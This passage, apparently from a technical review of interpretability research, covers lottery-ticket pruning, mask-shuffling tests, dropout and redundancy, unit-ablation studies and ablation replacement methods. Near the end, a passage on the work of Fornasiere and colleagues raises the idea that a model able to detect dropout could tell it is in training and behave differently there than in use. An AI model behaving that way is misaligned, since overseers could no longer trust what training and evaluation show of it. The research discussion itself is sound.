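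Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4 percent of the virtual weights would preserve 90 percent of the total helpfulness, ignoring interactions. That is still about 8 million weights, more than the number of parameters in the original transformer. They suspect that better scores would not greatly reduce this number, and that progress depends on finding different units with fewer important connections.

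## Lottery tickets: small subnetworks that train well

Pruning can remove most of a network's weights and leave it working. But when engineers gave the remaining small network new random weights and trained it from the start, it usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the small network often trains well if it gets back the starting weights it had inside the large one. Some people have since treated such subnetworks as the part of the large network that performs its function, which is a much stronger claim than that they train well.

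### The hypothesis and the procedure

The hypothesis is that a dense network (one with all its connections) with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most as many steps. More formally, let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. The full network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j, with test accuracy a. The subnetwork starts from m ⊙ θ₀, the starting weights multiplied by the mask, and reaches its lowest loss at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis says that some mask exists with

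j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|,

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of weights kept and |θ| the number in the full network. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because it drew lucky starting weights. They look for one by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the network from θ₀.
2. Permanently set the smallest remaining weights to zero, typically 20 percent of them.
3. Reset the other weights to their values in θ₀.
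4. Train again, and repeat.

*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the sparsity after i rounds as 1 − (1 − p)^i, where p is the fraction of the remaining weights removed in each round. At 20 percent a round, about 21 percent of the weights remain after seven rounds and 3.5 percent after fifteen.

Frankle and Carbin first tried this on LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. A subnetwork with 21 percent of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than the full network. One with 13.5 percent was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and one with 3.6 percent trained about as fast and was about as accurate. In three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pruning raised accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points.

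A control experiment kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. LeNet then began to lose accuracy when 21 percent of its weights remained, compared with 2.9 percent for the winning tickets, so the pattern of connections alone can't explain the result. The winning tickets' weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so they did not start out close to their final values.

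Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that how well a ticket trains depends mostly on the signs of its starting weights. They could give every surviving weight in a layer the same magnitude, and the ticket trained about as well as before, provided that each weight kept its original sign.

### Larger networks and rewinding

Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in two deeper image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, at the usual learning rate. The subnetworks did no better with their original starting weights than with new ones. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training solved the problem for VGG-19, but it helped ResNet-18 only at a lower learning rate.

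Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a more general fix, which was to rewind the surviving weights to their values at an early training step instead of their values before training. The first two networks in the table classify CIFAR-10 images and the other two classify ImageNet images.

| Network | Accuracy lost with a reset to step 0 | Training before rewinding works | Training before the full network is stable |
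|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 points | 0.8% | 3% |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 points | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 points | 5.5% | 20% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 points | 3.5% | 16% |

The last column concerns their explanation. Training shows a network its examples in random order, so two runs from the same starting weights finish with different weights, W₁ and W₂. The researchers mixed the two in varying proportions and measured the error E of each mixture. The barrier between the runs is

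max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂)), for α from 0 to 1.

If the barrier is close to zero, the two solutions are linearly mode connected, and the starting point is stable. All four networks in the table were unstable at step 0, and mixtures of their two solutions did no better than random guessing. The networks became stable early in training, and most of their pruned versions became stable sooner.

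At the high sparsities in the table, pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable, and both properties appeared at about the same rewinding step. A plausible reason is that the mask comes from the final weights of one run, but the subnetwork then trains on the examples in a different order. If the order still determines which solution training finds, the mask may suit a solution that the second run never approaches. However, the link between stability and accuracy is a correlation, and in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the two properties appeared at about the same step over only part of the range of sparsities.

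A rewound subnetwork has had some training as part of the full network, so its success isn't evidence about random starting weights. Frankle and colleagues therefore don't call it a winning ticket, though other researchers often call it a ticket.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that tickets exist broadly but are very hard to identify before training. It quotes Frankle as saying that people should no longer research them.

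### Being trainable and being used

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training of the full network "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". If so, a ticket would show which weights carry the full network's function. They labelled the conjecture untested, and finding a ticket doesn't test it, because the ticket is retrained with all the other weights removed.

Suppose two inputs, a and b, are equal in every training example, and the full network outputs 0.5a + 0.5b when the correct answer is a. Removing b halves the output, but retraining then raises the remaining weight from 0.5 to 1, and the small network is always right. It meets the definition of a ticket, although the full network relied equally on both inputs. Keeping b instead would have given an equally good ticket.

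Finding out what the full network uses requires keeping a subnetwork's weights at their trained values, removing all the others and measuring the behaviour without further training. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, note that accuracy falls immediately after pruning and that engineers typically restore it with a little more training. When accuracy falls this way, the surviving weights at their original trained values were not sufficient to match the full network's accuracy. Even if accuracy does not fall, the mechanism may differ, as Asiaee found by swapping activations between images.

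### Subnetworks that work without training

Some subnetworks can do the task before their weights are trained. This version of the idea is often called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues discovered the effect by applying masks to untrained networks. A small untrained network classified handwritten digits with about 10 percent accuracy, as expected by chance. A mask that kept only the weights that had become largest in a separate training run raised accuracy to nearly 40 percent. When the mask also removed weights whose sign had changed in that run, accuracy rose to about 80 percent.

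They explain this by describing masking as a form of training. Suppose that training would move one weight from 0.3 to 0.02 and another from 0.3 to 0.5. The mask sets the first weight to 0, which is close to its trained value, and leaves the second at 0.3. Across many weights, this moves the network a considerable part of the way to its trained state. When they froze the removed weights at their starting values instead of zero, the tickets generally did worse.

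Next they optimised the mask directly and left the weights random. When they rescaled the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones, the best masks gave 98.0 percent accuracy on digits, compared with 97.7 percent for ordinary training. Their deepest network reached 76.5 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3 percent for ordinary training.

These experiments also show that a network can contain a good subnetwork without using it. The untrained network contains a subnetwork that classifies digits almost perfectly, but the full network's answers are no better than chance because the other connections overwhelm the useful ones.

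Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up to ImageNet with an algorithm called edge-popup. Each connection has a fixed random weight and an adjustable score, and the network uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. Training changes the scores. For a connection from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

s_uv ← s_uv − η · (∂L/∂I_v) · w_uv · Z_u,

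where η is the learning rate, L the loss, I_v the total input to v, w_uv the fixed weight and Z_u the output of u. A connection gains score when its contribution pushes v in the direction that lowers the loss. Connections outside the current subnetwork get updates too, so they can return.

Edge-popup searched a Wide ResNet-50 whose 69 million weights had random signs and a single magnitude within each layer. It found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights with 73.3 percent accuracy, the same as an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 of about that size. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 had 78.1 percent. The search supplies a great deal of information, so this result doesn't show that the ability was present all along. Specifying which 30 percent of the 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, and the algorithm chose those weights using the training images and their labels.

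There are also theoretical reasons to expect such subnetworks. If a given subnetwork happens to do the task well with some tiny probability q, and there are S subnetworks, then the chance that none does is roughly

(1 − q)^S.

Since S grows extremely fast with the width of the network, this chance goes to zero. The formula is only an intuition, because it treats subnetworks as independent although they share weights. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) made the idea rigorous. As *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) summarises the result, a large enough random network contains subnetworks that approximate any target network, and pruning alone can produce them.

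The core idea is easiest to see for one weight. If the target weight is 0.37 and we have a thousand random weights between −1 and 1, one of them will almost certainly be within 0.005 of the target. We keep that one and delete the rest. The proof for a full network is much more involved, but it also depends on having many extra weights to choose from.

Because the theorem holds for any target, it can't help us locate function. If a random network is large enough to contain a good digit classifier, it also contains one that confuses every 3 with an 8, and many others for unrelated tasks. So we can't infer from a subnetwork's existence whether training will develop it.

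### Shuffling the mask

Researchers use a mask-shuffling test to check whether the particular connections picked out by a ticket's mask matter. They randomly shuffle the mask's ones and zeros within each layer, changing which weights the layer keeps but not how many. The shuffled network should train worse if the particular connections matter. If it trains equally well, the only useful information in the mask was how much to prune each layer.

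Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested four methods that choose a mask before any training. One of them, SNIP, estimates how strongly each weight affects the loss by multiplying the weight by the slope of the loss. Shuffling the masks never reduced accuracy, and drawing new starting weights made no difference. Another method, GraSP, did equally well when the researchers reversed its ranking and removed the weights it rated most important. The methods still work better than removing weights at random from the whole network, but their success is not evidence for the theories of importance behind them.

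One reason, according to Singh and Liu (2021) in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, is that neither operation changes the distribution of each layer's remaining weights much.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, extended the test to lottery tickets found by training and reset to step 0. Shuffling did not lower their accuracy either. They then chose the mask using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, and trained the resulting subnetwork on the real data. It did as well as before, so the mask is very unlikely to have captured how the network recognises anything. Finally, they designed "random tickets", which choose connections at random and set each layer's share by a simple formula that keeps fewer weights in deeper layers. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-32 that reached 94.62 percent before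 pruning.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket, reset to step 0 | 92.61% | 91.37% | 88.92% |
| SNIP | 92.81% | 91.20% | 87.94% |
| Random ticket | 92.97% | 91.60% | 89.10% |
| Pruned after training, trained weights kept | 94.14% | 93.02% | 90.83% |
| The same, with surviving weights shuffled | 92.38% | 91.29% | 88.52% |

The lottery tickets in the first row came from a single round of pruning. Su and colleagues also shuffled tickets from iterative magnitude pruning, again with a reset to step 0, and got similar results. But on this network, resetting to step 0 doesn't produce winning tickets, so shuffling had no advantage to remove.

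The result does not carry over to iterative magnitude pruning in the settings where that method succeeds. On LeNet, the tickets had 98.2 percent accuracy, compared with 96.7 percent for random pruning and 97.5 percent for the same masks with new starting weights. In the rewinding experiments on the larger networks, subnetworks with random masks or new weights never caught up, whatever the rewinding step. Su and colleagues mention a direct test by Morcos and colleagues, who rewound their tickets to a slightly later step and found that shuffling the masks reduced accuracy at high sparsity.

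Masks also matter when the surviving weights keep their trained values. Pruning by magnitude after training preserved ResNet-20's full accuracy up to 73.8 percent sparsity, but only up to 49 percent with shuffled masks. The last two rows of the table above are weaker evidence for this because Su and colleagues kept the mask and shuffled the weights, which erases what the weights had learned even if the mask holds no information.

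A newer method seems to find specific connections close to the start of training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) optimises the mask to keep the sparse network's outputs close to the dense network's, and its masks pass such sanity checks. On ResNet-20 at 99.3 percent sparsity, it reached 74.0 percent accuracy after a 7.9-minute search, while rewinding reached 68.3 percent after 95.2 minutes. Both are far below the full network's accuracy of about 92 percent.

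### Many tickets for one task

The control with new starting weights implies that tickets vary with the random seed, so each seed needs its own mask. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets in every small network they tried, averaging over five runs, but a mask from one run did not work with another set of starting weights.

This doesn't prove that each seed leads to a different computation. Reordering the hidden neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, so two masks could have few positions in common and still describe the same circuit.

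Comparing masks for a single set of starting weights avoids that problem. Zhou and colleagues ranked weights by their final size (the original rule), by how much they had grown, by how far they had moved, and by a combination of initial and final size. Each rule gave subnetworks that matched or beat the full network at some sparsities, and ranking by growth worked at least as well as the original rule. Weights that grow tend to end up large, so the masks must overlap, but at most one can be the exact set of weights the full network uses.

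Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, suggest comparing subnetworks by the codes their neurons use for features rather than by their weights. They used small networks in which they could read off these codes. Winning tickets preserved places where the random starting weights were already close to a feature's final code and where the codes of different features would interfere little. Several combinations of places could meet these conditions. In these networks, choosing tickets by distance between codes often worked better than established weight-based scores. If larger networks behave similarly, different masks could preserve equivalent features, but so far the evidence comes only from toy networks.

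### Signs of function in tickets

Tickets carry some information about what a network has learned. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi et al., 2023) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and generalises to new ones only much later. When the researchers retrained the network from its original starting weights, masks taken after it had generalised greatly shortened this delay, but masks taken during memorisation did not. Both kinds of mask come from the same network and training data, so the difference suggests that the later masks capture something about the general solution, though this may be only which connections make that solution easy to learn.

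Morcos and colleagues also found that a ticket identified on one image dataset, with rewinding, could train well on others. Their shuffling result makes it unlikely that the amount of pruning in each layer fully explains this. But a ticket that works for several tasks probably reflects something that images have in common, and it can't show the computation specific to any one task.

Frankle and Bau examined pruned networks with network dissection, which identifies units that respond to recognisable concepts. They pruned ResNet-50 in steps of 20 percent with a version of rewinding, and the number of interpretable units held steady until pruning began to reduce accuracy. Small networks can therefore learn as many recognisable features as large ones. However, each pruned network had been retrained, and the count does not show that the same units kept the same roles or that any of them affects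 the output. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a related result in a vision transformer, where pruning made the weights more modular but not the computation.

### Language models and game-playing agents

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a large enough random subset of a pretrained language model's parameters reliably suffices for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This kind of training rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. On image tasks, by contrast, random subnetworks had done worse than those from iterative pruning.

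The word "ticket" has a different meaning here because the parameters outside the subset keep their pretrained values and still take part in the computation, whereas the original procedure removes them. The result is therefore about where training can make a change, which seems to be almost anywhere. This is another reason not to treat the few weights that reinforcement learning changes as the site of the new behaviour, since many other sets would have worked.

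Other researchers have found winning tickets in reinforcement learning agents by pruning them, but an agent can also end up relying on few neurons without pruning. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to play Pong, Freeway, Breakout and Space Invaders. In some agents, the image-processing layers kept their random starting weights and only the later layers learned. These agents used far fewer neurons in the layer after the image-processing layers than agents in which every layer learned, and the gap was widest in the simpler games. In a version of Pong with partly random controls, between 5 and 11 neurons were in use. The number of neurons an agent uses thus depends on how it was trained as well as on the game, so a small set that suffices in one agent may be weak evidence of how another agent plays.

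## Dropout and robustness that training creates

Training affects both how many neurons a network uses and how much damage it can withstand. Some training methods deliberately damage the network at every step. The best known, dropout, switches off a random selection of units for each training example. After such training, a network may keep working without a given unit simply because its weights have adapted to that unit's absence.

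### Training with units missing

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several specific others. Each time they showed the network a training example, they omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5. After training, they used all the units but halved their outgoing weights, since twice as many were active. The best published result for a standard network on a test set of 10,000 handwritten digits was 160 errors, and dropout reduced this to about 130.

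A common variant rescales the activations during training instead. It replaces the activation h_i of each unit with

m_i · h_i / (1 − p),

where p is the dropout rate and m_i is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average activation the same, so the weights need no adjustment afterwards.

Suppose the output depends on a signal with a value of 1, and the dropout rate is 0.5. If one unit carries the signal, dropout removes it entirely on half of the training examples. If four units carry copies and each contributes a quarter, the signal disappears entirely only when dropout removes all four, which has a probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The copies also make the signal steadier. If the units contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, adding up to 1, the variance of the signal during training is

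(p / (1 − p)) · Σ c_i².

The variance is 1 for the single unit and 0.25 for the four copies. When the loss is a squared error, this variance adds directly to it, so training can reduce the loss by spreading the signal evenly over more units.

After training, all units are active and both networks output 1. Removing one unit takes the first network's output to 0 and the second's to 0.75, which may not be enough to change its answer. Removing the signal completely takes either output to 0, so both networks depend on it equally. Someone who tested one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the signal matters more in the first network, because robustness to dropout shows how a network stores a function rather than how important the function is.

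Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, estimate how strongly dropout pushes deep networks towards redundancy. If a layer can transmit an amount of information C, and dropout erases a fraction D of the units in each of N layers, a code with no redundancy transmits only about C(1 − D)^N. A redundant code that the network can repair along the way transmits about C(1 − D), whatever the depth. With a dropout rate of 0.2 and ten layers, the code with no redundancy transmits about 11 percent of C, and the redundant code about 80 percent.

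Marshall and Kirchner also trained image networks with different dropout rates. At higher rates, the activations varied mainly along fewer directions, which suggests more redundancy. Random projections of the activations also explained more of the input. They did not identify the code itself, but if dropout spreads information this widely, a probe may succeed almost anywhere in the network, including in places that later layers hardly use.

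Dropout encourages copies only of signals that lower the loss, so many copies are some evidence that a signal was useful. This gives the argument from survival some support, but copies have other causes too. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so many units will respond alike even without dropout. And a network trained without dropout may have only one copy of an essential signal.

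### Memorising and generalising networks

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that networks which generalise withstand the deletion of more units than networks which memorise. They trained image classifiers on correct, partly shuffled or fully shuffled labels. Shuffling destroys any rule connecting images to labels, so a network can fit the shuffled examples only by memorising them. The researchers then set units to zero in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on fully shuffled labels has learned nothing that applies to new images.

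On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals. On the first two datasets, they were also more sensitive to random noise added to every unit. Morcos and colleagues argue that a list of arbitrary labels takes more information to store than a rule does, so a memorising network should use more of its capacity, and a random removal is more likely to affect something it uses.

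The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels, which are an extreme case. Of 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best withstood more removals than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, suggest using this kind of test to check whether a network relies on undesirable memorisation.

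Dropout can hide memorisation from a test that removes units. A network that memorises can become robust to dropout by storing copies, but training does not encourage more copies than the dropout rate requires. To test this, Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Whether the labels were correct or shuffled, accuracy hardly fell until the share of removed units reached the rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster, so removing only a tenth of the units would not have revealed the difference.

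The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, so much of their robustness seems to come from the solution they learned rather than from damage during training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples, made CIFAR-10 networks much more robust to the removal of units, although it never switches units off. A comparison of robustness between two networks is therefore hard to interpret unless they had the same kind of training.

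### Do class-selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the units that are easiest to interpret are the most important. They gave each unit a selectivity score,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then removed units one at a time and measured the rise in loss.

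The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 for digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. Depth may partly explain why selective units seemed less important on CIFAR-10. Selectivity rose with depth, while removals in early layers did more damage, so pooling the layers would give a negative correlation even if there were none within any layer. When the researchers analyzed the layers separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship.

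Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, describe several experiments that complicate this result. Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing class-selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes but often left overall accuracy unchanged, because accuracy on other classes rose. Ukita (2018) found that removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less orientation-selective ones. Orientation-selective units have a clear meaning but low class selectivity, because edges occur in every class. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result when they removed single units, but their experiments removing many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

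Leavitt and Morcos wanted to avoid the problem of redundancy, so they changed selectivity during training instead of removing units afterwards. They minimised

ordinary loss − α · (average selectivity),

so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy about where it had started, and further reductions lowered it. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lose only 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity, on the other hand, lowered accuracy at even the smallest setting they tried.

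A network could satisfy the new loss by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. In those layers, information about classes was evidently still available in combinations of units, though not in single units.

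These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Penalising selectivity, like retraining a lottery ticket, produces a different network, which may solve the task in another way. To answer a question about an existing network, researchers still have to intervene on that network.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, probed and ablated groups of units in four trained image classifiers. For each class, they divided the units of every layer into 16 equal groups by how selective the units were for that class and how active they were overall. They trained a probe on each group to identify the class. Separately, they set all of the group's units to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

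Removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. For bookcases, removing it from one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places. Selectivity alone poorly predicted the damage. Something similar may hold in language models, where Tiwari and colleagues found more of the causally important SAE features when they combined a probe's weights with the features' activation statistics.

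Activity matters partly because of the method, since setting a unit to zero is a larger change if the unit is usually very active. Hayne and colleagues also measured selectivity as the difference between two averages, whereas the earlier index divides that difference by their sum. A unit that averages 10 for one class and 8 for the rest has a difference of 2 but scores only 0.11 on the earlier index. A unit that averages 0.2 for one class and 0 for the rest has a difference of only 0.2 but gets the maximum score of 1. The two groups of researchers may therefore disagree partly because they called different units selective.

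Probes also did well on units that responded much less to the class than to other classes, but removing those units had little effect, possibly because such a unit is already close to zero on images of the class, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. The unit's low activation might still help the network recognise the class. Testing this would require activating the unit on those images and checking whether recognition fails.

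### Redundant units and retraining

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for redundancy directly by removing units in pairs. Their digit classifier had 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6 percent. Removing one of these units lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. Removing some pairs did more damage than the combined damage from removing each unit alone. With one pair, the network misclassified more than half of all sixes only when both units were missing.

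Meyes and colleagues take this as a sign that the two units represent the same features, but it could also happen with different features. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 and each unit contributes 0.6 to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.4, and the answer stays correct. Removing both leaves −0.2, and the answer changes. The units are redundant in that the answer stays correct when either one is removed, but they need not represent the same features. Measuring the lead instead of accuracy would show that their effects add up.

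They also tested how well a larger classifier, VGG-19, could recover from losing filters. They removed a quarter of the filters in one of its two most sensitive layers and retrained the network. After one pass through the training images, the share of images with the correct class among the network's top five guesses was within one percentage point of its original value. They repeated this until about 80 percent of the layer's filters were gone, and the share still recovered to within four percentage points.

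One pass through ImageNet supplies 1.2 million labelled images, enough for the remaining weights to learn a replacement, so this recovery doesn't show that the network already had a backup.

### Several features on one neuron

Dropout encourages a network to spread one feature over many neurons, but noise during training can also lead several features to share one neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random starting weights make some neurons slightly better than others at representing a given feature. Two features may by chance have the same best neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the same best neuron, so we should expect about five such pairs.

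Regularisation and noise can both lead two features to share a neuron. Noise could do so because a neuron that is firmly off passes no noise to later layers. A network can therefore reduce the total noise by keeping most neurons off and having each feature drive one neuron far above its threshold. If two features start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, both may end up concentrated there.

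The two effects of noise can also occur together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the hypothesis that dropout leads to redundant representations, which in turn lead to neurons with mixed responses. If every feature needs several copies, it takes fewer features before the copies have to share neurons.

Suppose that one neuron responds to both birds and bookcases by accident. If removing it harms the recognition of both, then both depend on that neuron. This doesn't show that the network uses a common computation for them, or that it has run out of room to represent them separately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that mixed responses alone don't establish their cause. Recovering more features than a layer has dimensions would show that the layer holds that many, but labelling its neurons by what they respond to would not.

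### Dropout in language models

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that many recent language models are trained without dropout, though some developers still use it at scale. Models trained without dropout can still be robust, as the activation plateaus show. Some of them also self-repair, meaning that later components offset part of the damage from an ablation.

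Some forms of dropout remove larger parts of a network, such as attention heads or whole layers. Fornasiere and colleagues cite *Reducing transformer depth on demand with structured dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019), which describes a method for dropping layers. As the title suggests, the aim is a model from which engineers can later remove layers. This is possible in principle because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so skipping a layer only leaves one term out of a sum. If training skips each layer a fifth of the time, a 24-layer model runs about 19 layers in a typical step, and the layers after a skipped one have to work without its output.

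Removing one layer from the finished model then recreates an ordinary training condition, so if the output barely changes, that is only weak evidence that the layer does nothing. The results on digit classifiers suggest testing with more layers removed than during training, since copies formed in response to dropout may fail only beyond that point. Results on small classifiers can't establish whether transformers behave the same way.

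### Models that detect the perturbation

Fornasiere and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models can recognise a perturbation as a perturbation. They gave eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters a prompt containing two sentences. They applied dropout or added random noise to the attention and MLP outputs of every layer, but only on the tokens of one sentence. Then they asked the model which sentence they had perturbed. When the perturbation was strong enough, all eight models were right about 80 percent of the time or more, and most were always right.

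The researchers also asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals, to check whether a model favoured whichever sentence had unusual activations. The perturbed sentence was the wrong answer about half the time, but two Qwen models that located the perturbation perfectly answered over 95 percent of these questions correctly. For most models, the researchers also ruled out the explanation that the perturbed sentence merely seemed less probable as text.

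The models could often detect a perturbation without a second sentence for comparison. When there was no perturbation, no model reported one more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the highest noise level that left simple comprehension intact, most models reported a perturbation at least 95.9 percent of the time. The figure for dropout was at least 66 percent.

Telling dropout from noise was much harder. When asked to choose between "dropout" and "noise", Qwen3-32B nearly always chose "dropout". When the options were "masking" and "jitter", it had little initial bias toward either word and identified noise correctly up to 86.7 percent of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels produced the same pattern. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a simple probe could easily distinguish the two perturbations, so it is unclear how the model connects the difference with the right words.

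These results complicate the argument from sensitivity because the usual measure of an ablation's effect, Δ(S), counts every change in the model's predictions. Some of the change may come from losing what the part computed, and some from later layers responding to signs of damage in the activations. If an ablation made a model more likely to comment on garbled text, the KL divergence would rise even if the ablated part normally plays no role in producing such comments. This effect differs from the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, in which the replacement value gives later layers false information about the input.

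It is unknown how much this matters in ordinary ablation experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues asked the model directly about the perturbation, and they usually perturbed every layer across a whole sentence, though perturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better. Removing one attention head while a model completes a sentence is a much smaller disturbance. Perturbing an unrelated part by the same amount would show roughly how much the model responds to disturbance in general.

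If a model trained with dropout could detect it, the model would have a cue that it was being trained, because dropout is normally off in use. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that such a model could have an incentive to behave differently in training. Perturbing its activations might then recreate the training conditions, and the behaviour that survived might not be the model's behaviour in ordinary use. According to their technical reports, none of the eight models had trained with either perturbation, so this possibility remains untested.

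## Ablation and its controls

Ablation experiments need several controls, because the measured effect combines the loss of what a component computed with everything else that replacing the component does to the network. One control is to perturb an unrelated part of the network by the same amount.

### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be the value of a component on input x, such as the output of an attention head, and let X′ be another random input from the same task. The table lists four common ways to replace A(x). M is the original model, M_a is the model with the component fixed at a, and L measures the distance between their outputs.

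| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | What happens if it writes its average value on every input? |
| Resample | A(X′) | What happens if it responds to a different input? |
| Optimal | a* = argmin_a E[L(M_a(X), M(X))] | How closely could the model match its own outputs if the component were a constant? |

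None of these replacements depends on x, so each removes all the information about x that the component could pass to later layers. They can still give very different results. The table gives the average squared error after each ablation for two examples. In the first, the output is y = A, where A is 9, 10 or 11 with equal probability. In the second, the output is y = A², where A is −1 or 1 with equal probability.

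| Ablation | y = A | y = A² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100.67 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 1 |
| Resample | 1.33 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0.67 | 0 |

In the first example, zero ablation mostly measures the effect of removing the constant 10, much as zeroing a massive activation does. In the second, the output is 1 whichever of its two values A takes. Mean ablation still causes an error because it sets A to its average, 0, which A never takes. Resampling uses only values that occur, but in a real network the resampled value may contradict what other components represent about the current input.

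Optimal ablation can't do more damage than the other three methods. Each of them uses either one constant or a random choice among constants, and the average damage over a set of constants is never lower than the damage from the best one. Li and Janson attribute all damage beyond this minimum to spoofing, because the best constant removes just as much information.

The methods were compared on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name that appears only once. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zero ablation. By this measure, the unnatural replacement value accounted for about two thirds of the apparent importance under mean ablation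 and almost nine tenths under zero ablation.

The choice of ablation method also changes which components look most important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names and so keeps most of the context the same. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is only a reference point, and it requires prompts that researchers can match closely.

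Optimal ablation requires researchers to search for the best constant by gradient descent, and a poor search makes the measured damage too large. Even the best constant may give later layers false information, so some spoofing can remain.

### Removing parts of the input

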